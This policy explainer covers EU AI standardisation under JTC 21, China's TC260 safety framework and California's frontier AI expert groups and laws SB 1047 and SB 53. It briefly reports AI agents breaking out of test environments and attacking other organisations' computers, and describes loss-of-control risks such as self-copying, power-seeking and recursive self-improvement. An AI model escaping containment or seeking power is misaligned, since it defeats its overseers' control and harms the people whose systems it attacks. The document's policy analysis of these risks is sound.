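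A researcher usually joins a JTC 21 working group through the national standards body, which can appoint members of its mirror committee. In Luxembourg, for instance, the 28 delegates on the national AI committee get access to both JTC 21 and SC 42, its international counterpart. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, attended JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 through the national route, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) edits the newsletter for JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness.

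The other way to join a committee is through a liaison organisation, which can send experts but can't vote. EU law reserves a role for four such organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Although it can't vote, Small Business Standards, the group for small firms, chairs the working group that is writing the risk management standard. Other civil society groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part.

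Europe has no single fee for joining a standards committee, but national bodies may charge for membership, and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Time is a greater barrier than money. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents, and Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described gathering feedback while attending meetings as a full-time job. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. A researcher who can spare the time may therefore have far more influence than would be expected from one seat among 200.

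Public money covers part of this. The EU pays ETUC about €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC about €1.37 million, but these grants are for all their standards work, not only AI. A separate programme, StandICT.eu, funds individual experts who need support.

People who can't join can still comment during the public enquiry, which has lasted about 12 weeks in recent cases, though some countries stop taking comments earlier. Reading the draft can also cost money. DIN, the German standards body, sold its English edition of the risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), from €173.40. By this stage, experts have spent a year or more negotiating the text, so outsiders are more likely to get a clause corrected than to change the method.

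### The risk management standard

The draft standard on risk management is prEN 18228, where "prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final. According to DIN's project page, *AI Risk Management*, the project started on 9 April 2024. CEN and CENELEC sent a version dated May 2026 to public enquiry, and DIN published a German and English edition of it in October.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out a process based on product safety. It treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Several definitions come from standards for medical devices, whose makers have long had to show that the remaining risk to patients is acceptable.

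Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept. It then looks for hazards in both the intended use and foreseeable misuse of the software. One hazard might be training data with few women in technical jobs. In the draft's terms, this could lead to a risk scenario (the software ranks women too low), a hazardous situation (an employer relies on the ranking) and a harm (a qualified woman doesn't get an interview). The company estimates the probability and severity of this harm and compares the result with its criteria.

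If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it. Under the AI Act, it first changes the design, for example by training on better data, then adds safeguards, and then gives users information. The company tests the system, judges the risk that remains after each measure and in the system as a whole, and keeps collecting information once the system is on sale.

The international standards are based on a different idea of risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the global standards organisations ISO and IEC, covers how an organisation manages its AI work and treats risk as something that affects the organisation's own objectives. The maker of the recruitment software could therefore count discrimination as a risk of fines and bad publicity, and weigh it against the profit from selling the product. The draft prEN 18228 instead considers the harm to the applicant, and expressly excludes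 risks to organisations from its scope.

This difference caused a long dispute in JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. The Commission ruled that the international text was unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. JTC 21 also declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of what ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) calls "the specificities of the European context".

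The companies therefore lost on the main point, although CEN and CENELEC later put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as an ordinary European standard. Other experts in the committee may have helped defeat the proposal, but the Commission's position was probably decisive because the Commission can refuse to cite any standard. Its reasons are on record, but the experts' arguments are in confidential documents.

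That confidentiality makes it very hard for outsiders to tell whether a safety researcher has changed prEN 18228. In late 2025 the working group dealt with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text, but the public can't see who made them or which ones succeeded.

The draft's definition of "state of the art" limits the researchers' influence. Companies have to take account of the state of the art, but a note explains that this means generally accepted good practice and doesn't necessarily include experimental research. Many methods for testing the most advanced models are still experimental.

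### Whether product-safety methods can protect rights

The AI Act uses harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which no earlier EU law had done in this way. Critics doubt that engineers can write standards for discrimination as they do for electrical faults. Giorgi asked how anyone could "technically translate human rights into standards". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the standards work, warned that a company could take every required step against bias and still sell a product that harms people.

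If the recruitment software wrongly rejected 2% of qualified women and 1% of qualified men, a safety engineer might consider both error rates low. A discrimination lawyer would ask why women are wrongly rejected at twice the rate of men and whether the company can justify it. Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity doesn't answer those questions, because the wrong is the difference between the two groups' error rates.

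Supporters can reply that rights law also involves judging whether an interference is proportionate, and that a company can't protect applicants from a problem it has never looked for. A structured search for hazards would at least make the company examine its data before selling the product. The Commission acknowledges that adding fundamental rights to product-safety law is a new challenge, and it asked CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts in fundamental rights.

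prEN 18228 tries to adapt the method. An annex covers how the protection of rights varies and how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them, but it is informative, so companies don't have to follow it. The draft as a whole requires "objective criteria" but, like the Code of Practice, lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

This may be unavoidable in a standard that covers everything from exam software to border control. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) predicted that neither the Act nor its standards would settle the hard legal and political questions behind the requirements. The Commission could still object when it checks the text. One of its criteria rules out arbitrary choices. Another calls for requirements on the product itself rather than on a company's competence or resources, and the draft has clauses on management responsibilities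 and staff competence. The drafters can answer that the Act requires a risk management system, which is hard to describe without saying who has to run it.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory published the best-known count of JTC 21's members in January 2025. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list, and the committee's secretariat didn't answer a request for one, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles. They then added people whom colleagues named in posts or whose membership appeared elsewhere online.

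| Group | People found | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The report's headline figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. It includes consultants because they don't have to disclose their clients, and insiders said large companies pay them to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

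The researchers couldn't confirm every membership and missed many people. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the committee's membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the researchers missed 57 members. Companies and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of the 57 worked for them, and about 68% if all of them did. The researchers see no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise their membership.

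Figures for national committees are more reliable because some committees publish lists of their members. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) puts the corporate share of members at 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Since these committees decide how their countries vote, their membership may matter more than the number of seats in the working groups.

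The Commission answered first, accepting in January 2025 that industry had a majority and calling this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that many more experts from civil society took part than in other product-safety work. A year later, citing a survey that the committee's own task group had launched in March 2025, it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

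Corporate Europe Observatory itself found that 62% of the people it identified did not work directly for companies. If the survey counted consultants as independents, both counts could be roughly right, and the disagreement would be about whom the consultants represent. The survey results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders can't check the categories or see how many people replied.

CEN and CENELEC's reply, which the Commission attached to its letter of February 2026, explains the confidentiality rules. It says the committee's website and newsletter go beyond the two organisations' usual practice, but it doesn't address the number of seats.

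Having many representatives on a committee doesn't prove that companies control it, and their defeat over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that they don't always get what they want. But one experienced participant described a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager. Because the process is based on consensus, a chair who doesn't know this could mistake one company's view for broad agreement. The problem would be largely solved if participants disclosed their employers and clients.

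Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only once a standard has been cited, and that releasing working papers would harm the standards bodies' business. It also rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the standards bodies, because those rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman still considered the transparency questions open and asked for a meeting by mid-June.

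Some academics propose a larger change, a "twin track" in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws, while standards for other products would stay under the present system (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*).

### How late standards helped to postpone the law

The Commission wanted the AI standards finished in 2025, in time for most of the high-risk rules to take effect on 2 August 2026. In February 2025 its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. By autumn, none had completed a public enquiry. Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large technology companies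 were stalling because they preferred international standards, but they offered no proof.

CEN and CENELEC's technical board responded with exceptional measures in October 2025. It allowed drafts to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some members objected and that the chair drew up a plan to take account of their concerns. The measures save time but give more of the drafting to the people who can already attend most often.

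The standards came too late for the date when the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* to make the start of those rules depend on the availability of standards and other support, so that companies wouldn't have to meet requirements before they had a practical way to show compliance. The amendments took effect six days before the rules were due to apply. According to *The National Law Review*, they move the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

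The Commission said it made the change because the standards were late, though it also wanted to reduce the burden on business. A shortage of experts on a technical committee helped delay the Act by 16 months for most high-risk systems. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" to replace the missing standards, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

### What is planned for general-purpose models

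None of this changed the dates for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the standards now in progress as covering high-risk systems. The Act also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but the Commission's 2025 request doesn't include any. In September 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided not to register new projects outside that request until the enquiries on the requested standards were complete. A European standard for frontier models is therefore probably years away.

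International standards work is closer to frontier AI than the European work is. ISO and IEC are preparing guidance on the risks of generative AI and a document on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Neither would by itself give a company a presumption of conformity in the EU, but either could become the first draft of a European standard, as international standards often have. In 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. Researchers who want to influence a future EU standard for frontier models may therefore need to start at the international level, where civil society has even less presence.

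### China's TC260

China's closest equivalent is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It is part of the state standards system and works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Companies, universities and state research institutes draft the texts in working groups. Chinese national standards are more open than European ones in one respect, because their forewords name the organisations and people who drafted them. TC260 also posts drafts online for public comment, usually for about two months. It did so in mid-2024 for its security requirements for generative AI services, which took effect as a national standard in November 2025. However, no independent national bodies vote on the standards, and the regulator has much more control over the agenda than the Commission has in JTC 21.

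TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in September 2024, is non-binding guidance. The first version already warned of loss of control, in which future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take power from humans. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles. China's national computer emergency response centre led the work on that version with research institutes and companies.

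Chinese scientists had raised these dangers before the first version came out. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, joined Yoshua Bengio and others in calling for "red lines" against AI that copies itself without human approval or seeks power. The framework's wording is similar, but it doesn't cite the statement or any researcher. The scientists may have persuaded the committee, or officials may have drawn on the wider international debate, including a declaration on AI safety that China signed in Britain in November 2023.

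## Expert groups convened by California's governor, 2024 to 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom of California has twice asked a small group of experts to advise him on frontier AI. The first group worked for almost nine months, published a draft and invited comments. Much of its advice went into SB 53, the law on frontier models that Newsom signed in 2025. The second group had two months in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. It recommended outside audits and shutdown powers much like those in SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

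### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the whole system down. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Fines for harm would have depended on the cost of the training compute, so a developer that had spent $100 million could have faced up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

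Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, quotes his veto message. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it was too strict about the basic functions of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

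No single compute threshold could satisfy both of these objections. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more models, but if many uses of large models are harmless, it should cover fewer.

### The Joint Working Group

On 29 September 2024 Newsom asked three people to study the question: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and drew its writers from their own institutions.

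The co-leads had 24 outside reviewers read the draft before they released it, including Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, all three of whom now sit on the EU's Scientific Panel. Other outsiders could respond in the public comment round that followed.

In its *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models promised a draft report in the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by the summer. It released the draft on 18 March and the final report on 17 June. Respondents had three weeks to comment on the draft. They answered five questions on a web form, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*, an early reading by the campaign group TCAI, praised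 the draft's support for outside verification, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

The group received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them, a more even balance than on many European standards committees. But the final report summarises the comments without naming respondents, because the form had promised them privacy. Outsiders can therefore trace a comment to its source only if the respondent published it.

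Newsom had asked for evidence, and the group interpreted the term broadly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that the science of testing AI models is too immature for policymakers to rely only on harms that have already happened. It also draws on simulations and the history of other industries, including tobacco, whose companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. Some respondents objected that AI companies publish far more about their risks than tobacco companies did, and that the report's historical cases were mostly policy successes.

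The group responded to the shortage of evidence by recommending rules that would produce more of it. Companies would publish information about their safety practices and report harmful incidents, employees could safely raise concerns, and outside evaluators would have legal protection. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but these recommendations suited a law based on disclosure better than one that required a company to prove its model safe before release.

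### How to choose a threshold

The working group sorted possible thresholds into four kinds, according to what they measure.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer knows the result | The group's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue or number of employees | At any time | Small companies can build influential and risky models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | A weak guide to risk that needs frequent updating |
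| The model itself | Score on a test of hacking ability | After training | Unclear which tests are trustworthy enough |
| Its impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know |

The group's main advice was to start from the purpose of the law. For example, legislators who want to protect start-ups can exempt companies with low revenue, while those worried about cyberattacks should look at what a model can do. The group concluded that a training-compute threshold should not be used alone and would work best as an easy first filter, followed by closer examination. It considered risk evaluations and evidence of downstream use promising, but not yet reliable enough to be the sole basis for a law.

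A state that adopted this approach for cyberattacks could use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to pick out a few dozen models and then test how well each one hacks. Only developers of models above a certain score would have strict duties, and officials could add a weaker model later if thousands of companies came to depend on it. This would be more accurate than a compute threshold alone, but a developer wouldn't know its full duties until it had finished training. The group warned that a company can hardly follow rules on training data if it learns only after release that they apply.

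The group also warned against letting companies decide whether a law covers them. It cited an earlier AI rule in New York that hardly any companies complied with. Outsiders can check a capability result by repeating the test, but they can check a compute figure only if someone monitors the data centres.

The report's own examples show how far capability and compute can diverge. It lists Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. The "32B" stands for 32 billion parameters. By the usual formula, a dense model of that size would cross 10^26 FLOP only after training on about 520 trillion tokens:

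10^26 / (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.2 × 10^14

That is 35 times the 15 trillion tokens assumed for the much larger model in the earlier examples. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would therefore almost certainly leave out a model that the governor's experts considered part of the frontier.

### What one submission asked for

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, commented on the thresholds chapter in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They agreed with most of the draft and made five recommendations. Arnold also commented on liability and insurance with a colleague, Gabriel Weil, according to *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025).

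| Request | Final report |
|---|---|
| Say clearly that a law will fail without a way to update its thresholds | The group lists a stronger emphasis on updating among its changes |
| Explain how to update safely, for example through regular reviews by a competent agency | Calls for ways to update both numbers and metrics, without these details |
| Recommend exemptions and tiers of duties as well as thresholds | Mentions exemptions for small businesses, as the draft had |
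| Single out capability tests as the best partner for compute | Favours risk evaluations and evidence of impact, without choosing a partner for compute |
| Add four criteria: how well a threshold tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how flexible | Keeps the draft's three: timing, ease of measurement and outside verification |

Only the first request clearly matches a change in the text, and the two lawyers may not have caused it. In its draft, the group had already recognised the need for updating, and it reports that many respondents asked for adaptable thresholds. It attributes its revisions to feedback in general, further review and the rapid pace of AI development, and nobody credited the lawyers' submission.

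The report partly departed from Arnold and Bernardo's position on compute. They had defended training compute as hard to evade and closely correlated with advanced capabilities. They argued that even when models use extra compute to answer, the one with more training tends to do better. The group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone, as other respondents had urged, and added distillation and more efficient algorithms to its list of problems. The two lawyers had raised both points, but by then so had many other people.

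Their second request contained the most practical advice. They expected legislators to resist updates because companies fear surprises and an agency might extend a law far beyond its original purpose. They proposed writing that purpose into the law, for example by limiting updates to the most advanced models, and setting a timetable and procedure for reviews. They cited SB 1047 as a warning, saying it allowed only an adjustment for inflation. According to the Assembly committee's account, however, the board could have changed the bill's scope by regulation.

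Several of these ideas appeared in SB 53 that summer even though the working group had not taken them up. The July version assigned one official to update the definition every year with outside input, and barred him from adding smaller or less advanced developers without the legislature's agreement. The final law has two tiers of duties, which the pair had also suggested. Legislators may have read the submission, but neither of the committee's analyses mentions it, and tiers and regular reviews are common in regulation.

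### How the report entered SB 53

The working group's influence on the bill is much easier to show. The committee analysed SB 53 in July and September 2025. In the July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee's staff wrote that the bill sought to implement the group's recommendations. Wiener said he had followed the report in letting the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, adjust the bill's scope.

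The wording of the July version supports him. It required the Attorney General, when updating the definition of a large developer, to consider how early a company could tell whether the law covered it, how complicated that would be to determine, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The report lists the same three criteria in the same order. This case meets all three conditions for influence because the advice was public before the July version, the bill matched it closely, and the bill's author credited the group.

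Wiener had a political reason to be generous. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill for lack of evidence, and would find it harder to reject one based on the advice of his own experts. Wiener had wanted rules for frontier models long before the group existed, so the report probably influenced the kind of law California passed more than whether it passed one.

In July the committee proposed more changes based on the report. Developers would have to describe the capability levels they used to judge danger and say whether they could shut a model down. From 2030 they would also need an annual outside audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The working group had supported outside assessment in general terms, and the committee proposed making it mandatory. It chose 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

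### What the legislature narrowed

By September, the bill no longer included the audit duty. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Attorney General lost the power to change the definitions, and the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations to the legislature. These changes are good evidence of the opponents' collective influence, though the committee didn't specify which organisation obtained which change.

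The September version raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but it also created a lower tier of duties for everyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with such a model and $300 million in annual revenue would have had every duty in the July version as amended by the committee. Under the final law, it has only the basic ones. It must publish a short report with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and follow the whistleblower rules. A developer with such a model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July version, and now has the basic ones.

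Only a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a standard for a good framework. A company has to say whether and how it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any.

Legislators broadened the definition of a catastrophic risk. The July version required that a risk could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final law lowered this to 50. They kept the alternative test of $1 billion in damage. But they narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which decides what companies must report. In July this included loss of control over a model that damaged property, and in September they limited it to loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A break-in to a company's computers, such as the one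 at Hugging Face, is hard to fit under that wording, and a year later Newsom asked the second group to help correct it.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he announced the working group. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a policy organisation's comparison of the bills, notes that the law drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its duties before training. Like SB 1047, the law covers only large models, a limit Newsom had criticised in his veto message. It only partly follows the group's advice on thresholds, because legislators combined compute with a second measure but chose the developer's revenue rather than the model's capabilities or use.

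### Industry's case against the revenue line

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations cited the report in opposing the bill. They quoted its warning that general thresholds based on a developer's size are "undesirable" because small companies can build risky models, as DeepSeek had shown. They argued that a law on catastrophic risk should apply based on the model, regardless of the company's size.

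The trade associations quoted the group correctly, but the same report says that legislators who want to protect start-ups may reasonably use a revenue threshold. DeepSeek is also a poor example for their argument. It is known for reaching the frontier with less compute, so removing the revenue threshold would not have covered a model like DeepSeek's if it stayed under 10^26 operations. To cover such a model, California would need a test of capabilities, which the trade associations did not propose in the passages the committee quotes.

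Anthropic supported SB 53 and defended the exemption for smaller companies, which it thought were less likely to develop powerful models. It also said that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. The law can stop a company from quietly abandoning its safety practices, but the companies with the strongest practices would have to change little.

The trade associations also cited the report to oppose a rule on models that companies use internally. The rule requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, and the associations feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal it. The passage they quoted deals mainly with what companies can safely make public, but these summaries are confidential. Elsewhere the report says companies can give sensitive commercial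 information to the government at little risk if officials protect it well. The associations had reason to ask whether the office can protect it.

### The second group

In an executive order on 18 September 2026, Newsom called for expert advice within two months. He told the state's Government Operations Agency to convene the experts in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services. Random Lengths News, a local newspaper that carried his announcement, reported that he was responding to the attack on Hugging Face and other recent incidents.

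The group had four members:

- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on the design of legal and technical rules for AI
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute
- Jason Goldman, an early Google and Twitter manager who became the first White House chief digital officer

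Hadfield had reviewed the 2025 draft, and Nelson had co-written an article on evidence-based AI policy with all three leaders of the first group. The new group therefore knew the earlier work, but it had far less time and fewer people than the first. The governor's announcements don't mention a public draft or a comment round like the one in 2025, so outside experts who disagreed with the four members had no obvious way to change their text before Newsom released it.

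He did so on 18 November, the deadline. Random Lengths News and CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, describe recommendations that go well beyond SB 53 and in places beyond SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Company says whether and how it uses outside evaluators | Mandatory testing by licensed verifiers |
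| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the whole system | No requirement | Developer must show that it can; the state can order it in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 48 hours |
| Safety standards | Board issues guidance | Each company writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline |

The group also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The Future of Privacy Forum says SB 53 already protects contractors, but according to the committee's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections. The group's recommendation suggests the committee is right.

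Newsom's order had already asked the group to consider outside verification, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of incidents, so its recommendations on these subjects don't show that the experts influenced him. The experts may have worked out the details and lent some authority to a political plan, which would be useful to a governor whom CalMatters describes as widely expected to run for president.

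Newsom's order had asked about checking companies' safety documents against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate. The experts instead wanted the state to set the baseline, so that two verifiers couldn't apply very different standards to similar models.

The order's four subjects also did not include limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. The group wants the state to be able to cap this work and to make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would be a new use for compute figures, which until now have measured the training of a single model. Automated development would also be hard to define, because engineers already use AI to write code and the state would have to decide when this help becomes automated development.

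### Whether more developers would be covered

Neither published summary mentions a change to SB 53's compute or revenue thresholds. The recommendations would mostly change what developers have to do and when. Independent testing, for example, would apply throughout training and development as well as at release. This would settle in California whether the law applies before a model's release. That question is still disputed in the EU, where some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover a company's tests of unreleased models.

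The governor's announcement says that "all AI companies" must follow the baseline standards. Taken literally, this would include thousands of companies that have never trained a frontier model. The press release may just be loosely worded, since CalMatters reports that the duty to demonstrate a shutdown applies to developers of "large AI systems". It will remain unclear which companies the recommendations would cover until a legislator turns them into a bill with definitions.

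### Verifiers as a permanent role for experts

Newsom's order also sped up the implementation of two recently signed laws that give specialists a more lasting role. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

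As verifiers, these experts would judge whether a particular company has done enough, while members of an advisory group can only suggest rules and wait for the legislature to act. Suppose a company claims in its framework that its model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. Under SB 53 alone, the company describes its tests and publishes the conclusion. If the legislature adopted the 2026 recommendations, a licensed verifier would run or check the tests and apply the state's standard. In the order, the governor also asked the group to consider placing verifiers permanently inside the companies.

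Verification organisations have a conflict of interest if the companies they audit choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. An auditor who finds too many problems may not get another contract. The expert group suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, and have the power to revoke a verifier's licence for lack of independence or technical skill. A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers.

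It is less clear that California has enough qualified verifiers. In the 2025 comment round, respondents described outside evaluation as immature, with few agreed standards and poor access to the models. The committee had thought auditors would need until 2030 to prepare for a much lighter duty, checking whether companies followed their own protocols. The market has probably grown since, but licensing alone won't train people to test frontier models. If the state hurries, it may license weak verifiers or rely on a few organisations that already work closely with the companies.

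### Reactions to the 2026 recommendations

The reactions CalMatters reported from officials and companies were friendly. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the progress on independent evaluation on the company's behalf. The co-leader of the 2025 group also goes by Tino Cuéllar, though the article doesn't mention a connection. If he is the same person, an author of the state's first set of advice now speaks for a company that the second set would regulate.

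Industry's earlier objections still apply to some of the proposals. Critics of SB 1047 called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open models. They had a point about open models, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Supporters can answer that the July attack involved agents under OpenAI's control, which the company could have shut down. The proposed state power would also be a last resort, for when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

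Others may find the recommendations too narrow, because the group dealt only with catastrophic risk and left out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. Its members reply that once the state has accredited auditors for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to test models for other harms. The same licensing system may help, but auditors would need different skills. Someone who specializes in testing whether models can hack isn't necessarily qualified to judge whether a chatbot harms a teenager's mental health.

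Newsom justifies state action by pointing to the lack of federal rules, since President Trump has rejected new AI regulation. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, saying it preferred federal law but that the development of powerful AI would continue without a consensus in Washington. With state-level rules, companies may face different requirements in each state. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict.

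Starting 7 December 2026, California legislators can introduce bills based on the report, but the two politicians most closely involved are leaving state office. Wiener has won a seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation, and Newsom's term is about to end. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He does not mention licensed verifiers or limits on AI-built AI in the statement CalMatters quotes.

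## California's yearly review of what counts as a frontier model

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess every year whether three definitions that determine whom the law covers still fit the technology. Under section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the Department must send its recommendations to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The Department can't change the definitions itself, because that requires a new law.

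### The three definitions

The three definitions narrow the large group of foundation models. The California Department of Technology reproduces them on its web page about the review, along with the aim that any update should serve.

| Term | Current meaning | Aim of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Cover models at the frontier of AI development |
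| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much compute for it | Cover developers who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year | Cover well-resourced frontier developers |

Each definition builds on the one above it. A higher compute threshold would shrink all three groups, whereas a higher revenue threshold would only move some companies from the full duties to the basic ones. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large company is a large frontier developer.

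The legislature's aims also limit what the Department can recommend. If a small company far behind the frontier built a dangerous model, for example, the Department could hardly recommend covering it without departing from those aims.

### What counts towards the threshold

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good answers:

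8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The model crosses the threshold only when the compute from pre-training and reinforcement learning is combined. Because the definition includes compute a developer "intends to use", a developer that plans both stages from the start is a frontier developer as soon as training begins. One that decides on reinforcement learning only after seeing the pre-trained model becomes a frontier developer later, perhaps unexpectedly.

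Distillation can keep a model with similar abilities well below the threshold. Suppose the model in the example has a trillion parameters, and its developer uses it to write 10 trillion tokens of text. The developer then trains a new model with 50 billion parameters on that text:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^24

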